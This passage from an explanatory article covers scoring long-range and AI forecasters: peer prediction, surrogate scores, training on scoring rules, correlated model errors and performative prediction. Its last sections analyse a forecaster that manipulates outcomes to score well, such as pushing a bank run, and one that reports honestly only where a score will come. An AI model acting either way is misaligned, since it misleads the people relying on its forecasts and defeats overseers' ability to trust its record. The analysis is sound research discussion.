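On this measure, the group trying to match superforecasters did as well as the group with prizes for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range instead of just the middle estimate, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly but significantly better.

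The experiment shows that the incentive makes people try, but not that agreement leads to the truth on distant questions. The superforecasters were a good target because they were more accurate on these ten questions, and nobody knows whether any group would be a good target for a question about 2100.

A second study illustrates the danger. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate American deaths from COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce them. The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year.

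Long-range forecasting is difficult, and the 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters thought possible. But the two teams had read the same epidemiological models and news, so they could agree and both be wrong. For the same reason, their agreement about the policies is weak evidence. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, which supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The research gave less support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the teams ranked highest among the single measures, though studies define such orders differently.

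After the study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, though usually not by much.

### Peer prediction and surrogate scores

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two people earn more the closer their answers are. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that this method draws out common knowledge, so information that only one person has may stay hidden.

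Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum is meant to reward honest answers without waiting for the outcome. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of people choose an answer that the typical prediction put at 20%, it earns the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, about 0.41. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each of them should expect her honest answer to be more common than predicted. The method rewards honesty under assumptions about how people's beliefs are related, and honest answers can still be wrong.

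Surrogate scores, also called proxy scores, keep an ordinary scoring rule but replace the unknown outcome with a substitute. Suppose the substitute is a yes-or-no signal that is wrong 10% of the time, whichever way the event goes. A forecaster says 80%, so her Brier loss would be 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. The surrogate score gives her

- (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.8 = −0.035 if the signal says yes, and
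- (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.8 = 0.715 if it says no.

If the event happens, the signal is yes 90% of the time, so her average surrogate score is 0.9 × (−0.035) + 0.1 × 0.715 = 0.04. This equals the loss she would get if she were scored on the actual outcome. The two are also equal if the event does not happen.

The calculation works only if someone knows the signal's error rate and the signal's mistakes are independent of the forecaster's. For a question about human extinction, nobody can estimate the error rate, and the only signals available come from other people's opinions. The choice of signal would then determine which forecaster scores better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. If an organiser puts a crowd's probability in place of the outcome in the Brier score,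 the group nearer the crowd wins, so the superforecasters win if the crowd's probability is below 1.69% and the experts win if it is above.

AI forecasters built on the same few language models are especially prone to shared errors, so agreement among ten of them may be no better evidence than a single forecast.

### Nearer events as stand-ins

Another approach is to look for useful early indicators, which are events in the next few years that would change the long-range forecast considerably whichever way they turned out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and propose scoring people both on accuracy and on how well they predict which questions other forecasters will find most informative.

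The movement test can measure how informative an indicator is. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 3% chance by 2100. She also thinks a particular event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 10% if the event happened and fall to 1.25% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%. Her expected squared change is 0.2 × 0.07² + 0.8 × 0.0175², or about 0.0012. Her total uncertainty is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, so the indicator would remove about 4% of it. An indicator that sounds alarming but would barely change her forecast would remove almost none of it.

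An organiser can score a forecast of an indicator in the usual way once it resolves, but the score doesn't show whether the indicator is connected to the catastrophe. If two people agree that an event has a 20% chance by 2030 but disagree about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe, they will get the same score, which won't settle their disagreement.

People who agree on how strongly an event is connected to a catastrophe may still disagree about the catastrophe's probability after the event happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the worried group started at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose both accept that some event is eight times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. If the event happens, the worried group should move to about 67% and the sceptics to just under 1%.

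Early indicators are therefore better for deciding when to revise a forecast than for proving who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, would be worth a great deal because so many lives are at stake. That value depends on someone acting on the forecasts, and on the same uncertain link between near and distant events.

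### Models trained only on old text

Long-range forecasting skill could be tested immediately if a forecaster knew nothing about the recent past. People cannot forget the last fifty years, but a developer could train a language model only on text written before some date and ask it to predict what happened next. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the dream experiment for long-term forecasting. There are few alternatives, since the study that Tetlock and colleagues scored after 25 years tested only people.

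A model trained on text up to 1970 could forecast the wars, border changes and inventions of the next fifty years, and researchers could score the forecasts the same day. They could vary the cutoff date, ask thousands of questions, and measure how quickly accuracy falls as events get further from the cutoff.

The experiment has difficulties. A model needs a lot of text, and much less survives from before 1970 than from after it, so the model would probably be weaker than the one whose forecasts people want to use. Later information also gets in if a modern editor has added notes to an old text or a library has dated a newer text too early. Archives tend to preserve and digitise what later generations found important, which gives the model a hint about what turned out to matter.

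The questions also introduce hindsight, as they do in tests on recent events. For example, asking whether a worldwide computer network will exist suggests that it will. Using rules to generate questions from the old text alone would help.

The outcomes also come from one history. A thousand questions about 1970 to 2020 are far from independent, because they share the end of the Cold War, the rise of China and the spread of computers. A model that happened to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union would get many answers right for that one reason. Several starting dates give more independent evidence, but overlapping fifty-year periods share many of the same events.

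### Worlds that can be run again

Freeciv is a computer game in which players build civilisations over many turns. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute can play on from the same saved position as often as they like. Astral Codex Ten points out that this lets them observe the whole distribution of outcomes.

A single forecast about a simulated game can be checked by rerunning the game, which isn't possible with a real event. Suppose an AI forecaster looks at a saved game and gives one civilisation a 45% chance of winning. The researchers run the game 1,000 times from that position, with different random choices by the computer players each time, and the civilisation wins 300 times. The estimated probability is about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the forecast was about 15 points too high. The researchers can measure this error without waiting for hundreds of other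 questions to resolve.

Replays also help with rare events. If something happens in one game out of a thousand, 100,000 replays should include about a hundred cases, enough to estimate its rate to within about 10% of its true value. An organiser can then tell whether a forecast of 0.1% or one of 1% is more accurate, which is very hard to do with ordinary questions. Judging a forecaster's general skill still takes many different positions, because one good forecast could be a lucky guess.

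The same replays can test causal forecasts. According to the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted, an AI system could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones, covering each combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.

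The institute has not yet reported results, and some of what it can learn will apply only to the game. Freeciv has fixed rules, which may be described in a language model's training data, and the probabilities depend on how the computer players are programmed. The game can produce many rare events, but not events of a kind that nobody thought of, because players cannot invent a technology that the designers left out.

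## Overseeing an AI forecaster by its scores

A human forecaster is scored after the work is done. Developers can also use scores to train an AI forecaster, by rewarding it for answers that score well. Users may then use the same kind of score to decide when to rely on the system.

AI systems are in some ways easier to test than people. An AI system can answer thousands of questions in a day, with the same instructions and the same news, and it can't improve its average score by skipping the hard ones. A developer can also ask the same question again with one instruction changed, whereas a person would remember the question. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a model's forecasts vary between runs because of random choices in text generation, differences in search results, and small computational differences that developers generally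 can't switch off. But a developer can measure this variation by asking the same question several times.

### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. To train a forecaster, a developer gives a model a question about an event whose outcome is already known, along with news from before a cutoff date. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability, and a scoring rule compares each probability with the outcome. Training then makes the answers that scored better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

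On a single question, this can reward the wrong answer. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the highest probability in the group scores best. Over thousands of questions these accidents should average out, and if the rule is proper, honest probabilities get the highest reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Future-as-Label*. They report that its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model seven times its size.

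In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether it matters which proper rule supplies the reward. They trained five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, differing only in the rule, on 7,076 questions drawn from the news, which resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast, and tested them on another 965. Three versions used the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two used rules from the "beta family", one putting most of its weight on low insurance prices in Schervish's theorem and the other on prices near 50%.

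The last column of the table measures discrimination, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
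| Beta, low prices | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta, prices near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training helped under every scoring rule, and the choice of rule mattered much less. The Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one by 0.0005 on the Brier score, about a fortieth of what either gained from training. Confirming a lead that small would take about 78,000 questions, even if the two models' forecasts typically differed by only 5 percentage points.

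The lead did not hold up when the researchers trained three models with each rule, changing only the random seed. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, and the Brier-trained ones averaged 0.1662. The Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the seed changed the score more than the choice of rule did. The log score result held up better, with all three log-trained models beating all three Brier-trained ones, which would happen one time in 20 if the rule made no difference.

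Using a statistical model of the forecasts, Turtel and colleagues also estimated that the Brier-trained models' answers contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' answers varied less at random. Averaging several answers reduces random variation but does not add missing information. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The Brier rule may therefore suit a system that answers each question many times, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

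In theory, all five rules reward honesty, so a perfect forecaster would report the same probabilities under any of them. But the rules penalize the same error by different amounts, which affects what kind of imperfect forecaster a limited amount of training produces. The beta rule that concentrates on prices near 50% gives less than a thousandth as much weight to a price of 10% as to a price of 50%. It therefore barely penalizes a model for forecasting 20% when 5% is right, which may be why the model trained on it stayed so badly calibrated.

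### Outcomes or market prices

Training on outcomes does not always work. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first tested this on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One small model learned from the correct answers. Another learned from coin flips whose odds were set by the correct answer, so a problem with the answer 40 gave "100" 40% of the time and "0" otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers did about as well as the second.

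Levy then trained small models on real questions. Those rewarded on actual outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything, but those rewarded for matching Polymarket's prices on 512 busy markets improved a great deal. The smallest model's log loss against the market price fell from 1.66 to 0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 0.62. These figures measure agreement with the market, so they don't show that the small models were better at predicting events.

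Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe rewarding a model for matching market prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias. If an event has a 10% chance, its outcome is a very noisy estimate of that probability, whereas a market price is usually close to it. But a model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes, and anyone who judges it by its agreement with the market will not notice them.

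Levy's outcome-trained models may also have been hurt by a common version of the training method, which divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model has written two answers, 10% and 0%. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the 0% answer has the lower Brier loss by 0.01. One time in ten it happens, and the 10% answer has the lower loss by 0.19. Over ten such questions, the 10% answer's total loss is lower by 0.10 on average. But with only two answers, dividing by the spread makes the gap between their rewards the same size every time. The 0% answer then gets the higher reward nine times in ten by the same margin, so the training rewards overconfidence even though the scoring rule is proper.

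Turtel and colleagues left this division out. Levy kept it, and acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. The division is probably not the whole explanation, because it pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%, not toward 50%. Levy's own explanation is that outcomes are too noisy to learn from efficiently at that scale.

Developers often add other rewards to the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents that use tools, adds one for answers in the right format. It proves that this reward leaves the best forecast unchanged, because a system can earn it in full whatever probability it reports. A reward that depends on the probability can change the best forecast. Suppose users like dramatic forecasts, and their ratings add 0.1 times the stated probability to the reward. Under the Brier score, the best report is then 5 percentage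 points above the honest one on every question.

### Models that retire before their questions resolve

In 2026 Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040. If a developer replaces its model every six months, it will have done so about 28 times by then, and the score will apply to a system no longer in use.

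Training has the same gap, since no question in the August experiment ran longer than 90 days and so no reward depended on a longer forecast. One also cannot assume that a successor forecasts as its predecessor did, given how much the scores changed when only the random seed was different.

But a developer can store an old model and run it beside the new one, so the old model's record gives some evidence about the new model's accuracy. The square roots of two forecasters' Brier scores on the same questions differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. Suppose an old model scored 0.16 on five-year questions, which has a square root of 0.40. The developer gives both models a new batch of five-year questions, and the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts is 3 percentage points. If the old model would score 0.16 on the new batch too, the square root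 of the new model's score must lie between 0.37 and 0.43, so its score would be between 0.137 and 0.185.

This works best when the new model forecasts much like the old one, but developers usually replace a model to get a better one. It also requires an old model with a record of long-range forecasts, and language models that forecast well are too recent to have one.

### Copies that share their errors

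The two systems gave similar answers about respiratory infections, but their agreement is weak support for either, because developers usually build such systems on a few similar language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation of errors between pairs of models was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

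That figure overstates the problem, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each says 50% plus or minus a random slip of about 10 points. Even if their slips are independent, their errors measured this way have a correlation of about 0.96. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

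Copies of a model, like correlated questions, add less information than independent ones would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies provide about as much information as two independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated. If a thousand agencies ask the same model about the same risk, they may all make the same mistake.

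Averaging the forecasts of several models helps only if the forecasts differ. The Brier loss of the averaged forecast equals the average loss of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the mean. For example, if two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their losses are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The averaged forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.09.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. xAI's Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers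 picked the best of 101 combinations on the same questions they used to score it, so the exact ranking may be due to luck.

Human forecasters could serve as an independent check, as long as they don't copy the models. Spiro looked for copying in forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have produced, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some copying may have gone unnoticed.

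### Forecasts that change what they predict

All the scoring so far assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event. But a published forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads. Since a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, researchers have called this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such a forecast can make itself wrong or make itself come true.

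Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of a wave of infections is above 50%, officials order social distancing and no wave comes. Otherwise, they do nothing and the wave comes.

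In other cases several forecasts are right. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They give a formula for the chance of a run after each possible forecast, from which one can calculate the expected Brier loss:

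| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all honest, because publishing any one of them makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. But announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss, because the announcement makes a run almost certain. A system that chose its forecasts purely to minimize its expected loss would therefore help to destroy the bank while getting excellent Brier scores.

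Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases where forecasts affect events. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to an honest one, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes rules that remove the incentive to manipulate events in a model where the user can carry out audits.

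Even a poor forecast can come true if people change their behaviour in response to it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system predicted whether each of 201 people would take one box or two. When the system always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over five rounds because more people took two. An observer looking only at the scores would have thought the system was improving.

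Training on past events avoids part of the problem, because the system's answers can't change outcomes that have already happened. The incentive to influence outcomes appears when developers reward a system for forecasts that people read.

One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, the chance of a wave with distancing and the chance without it. Both questions can have correct answers, but Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't guarantee honesty. Suppose the chance of a wave is 95% without distancing and 50% with it. If the forecaster says so, officials order distancing, and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she instead says 96% with distancing, officials see no point in it and don't order it. They can then score only her honest forecast of 95% without distancing, and her expected loss is under 0.05.

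Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. Each time the system makes a forecast, a random draw determines whether people read it. Usually they do, and the system receives no reward. Occasionally the forecast stays hidden, and an automatic process scores it once the outcome is known. The system can't increase its reward by alarming people, because it is rewarded only when nobody has seen the forecast. With a proper score, its best answer is the probability that the event happens if nobody reads the forecast.

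One experiment trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company whose fixed amount was 6, a prediction of 6 was therefore correct if unread but led to a profit of 7.8 if read. The network learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly but stayed wrong about the read ones.

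That is a drawback for predicting what will actually happen, but it suits warnings. Officials deciding whether to order distancing want to know what would happen if nobody acted on a forecast. The method has other drawbacks. If 1% of answers stay hidden, collecting 785 scored forecasts takes 78,500 questions. The organisers also can't ask again when an answer is hidden, because someone would then read the new answer. This is a serious obstacle for a popular system, since another copy may be giving thousands of people the same forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hidden answers exist only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answers need to be withheld.

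### Honest only where a score will come

Suppose one AI system reports its best estimate on every question. Another does so only when the outcome will be known in time to affect its score, and otherwise gives whatever probability its readers will find most plausible. If the two are equally skilled, they give the same probabilities on every scored question, so their Brier scores, calibration and discrimination are identical.

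A longer record does not help with this problem, because luck plays no part in it. Each outcome is as probable under one system's forecasts as under the other's, so ten thousand questions distinguish the systems no better than ten. Someone who began by thinking there was a 10% chance that a system was selective should still think so. This differs from the worry that skill may not carry over to distant questions, because the selective system may have the skill and not report what it knows.

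To behave this way, the system must recognise which questions will be scored in time to count. This is easy because good resolution criteria include a deadline, and a question with a deadline of 2100 will not be scored in time.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* discusses the general problem. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "inaccessible information" to mean things a model may have learned in order to make predictions but that are hard to extract, because nobody knows how to reward the model for explaining them honestly. If developers reward correct answers to questions they can check and plausible answers to the rest, a model that always gives the answer with the highest reward will earn at least as much as an honest one.

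Training tends to find simple solutions, but this gives only weak grounds for trusting an AI's forecasts on questions that won't be scored. Honesty everywhere may be simpler than honesty only on questions that resolve before some date, but "give the answer that will score best" is also a simple rule, and it produces honest forecasts whenever a proper score will be applied.

Making the scored questions hard to recognise is more useful. Developers already train forecasters on past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. A system that can't tell whether it is 2025 or 2027 doesn't know whether the outcome of a question about 2027 is already available. This may protect forecasts a few years ahead, but even a system confused about the date will recognise that a question about 2100 can't be scored soon. Checking for contradictions between answers is little help, since the selective system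 can keep its unscored answers consistent too.

There appears to be no published evidence that any AI forecaster behaves this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary track records could not reveal such behavior. Testing for it would require either asking a model trained only on old text long-range questions whose answers are now known, or finding a way to determine what a model has learned without relying on its answers.

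Something similar could happen without the system acting strategically. Training on questions that resolve within 90 days corrects a model's answers to such questions. The model's answers about 2050 could still reflect what people usually write about 2050, without lowering its scores.
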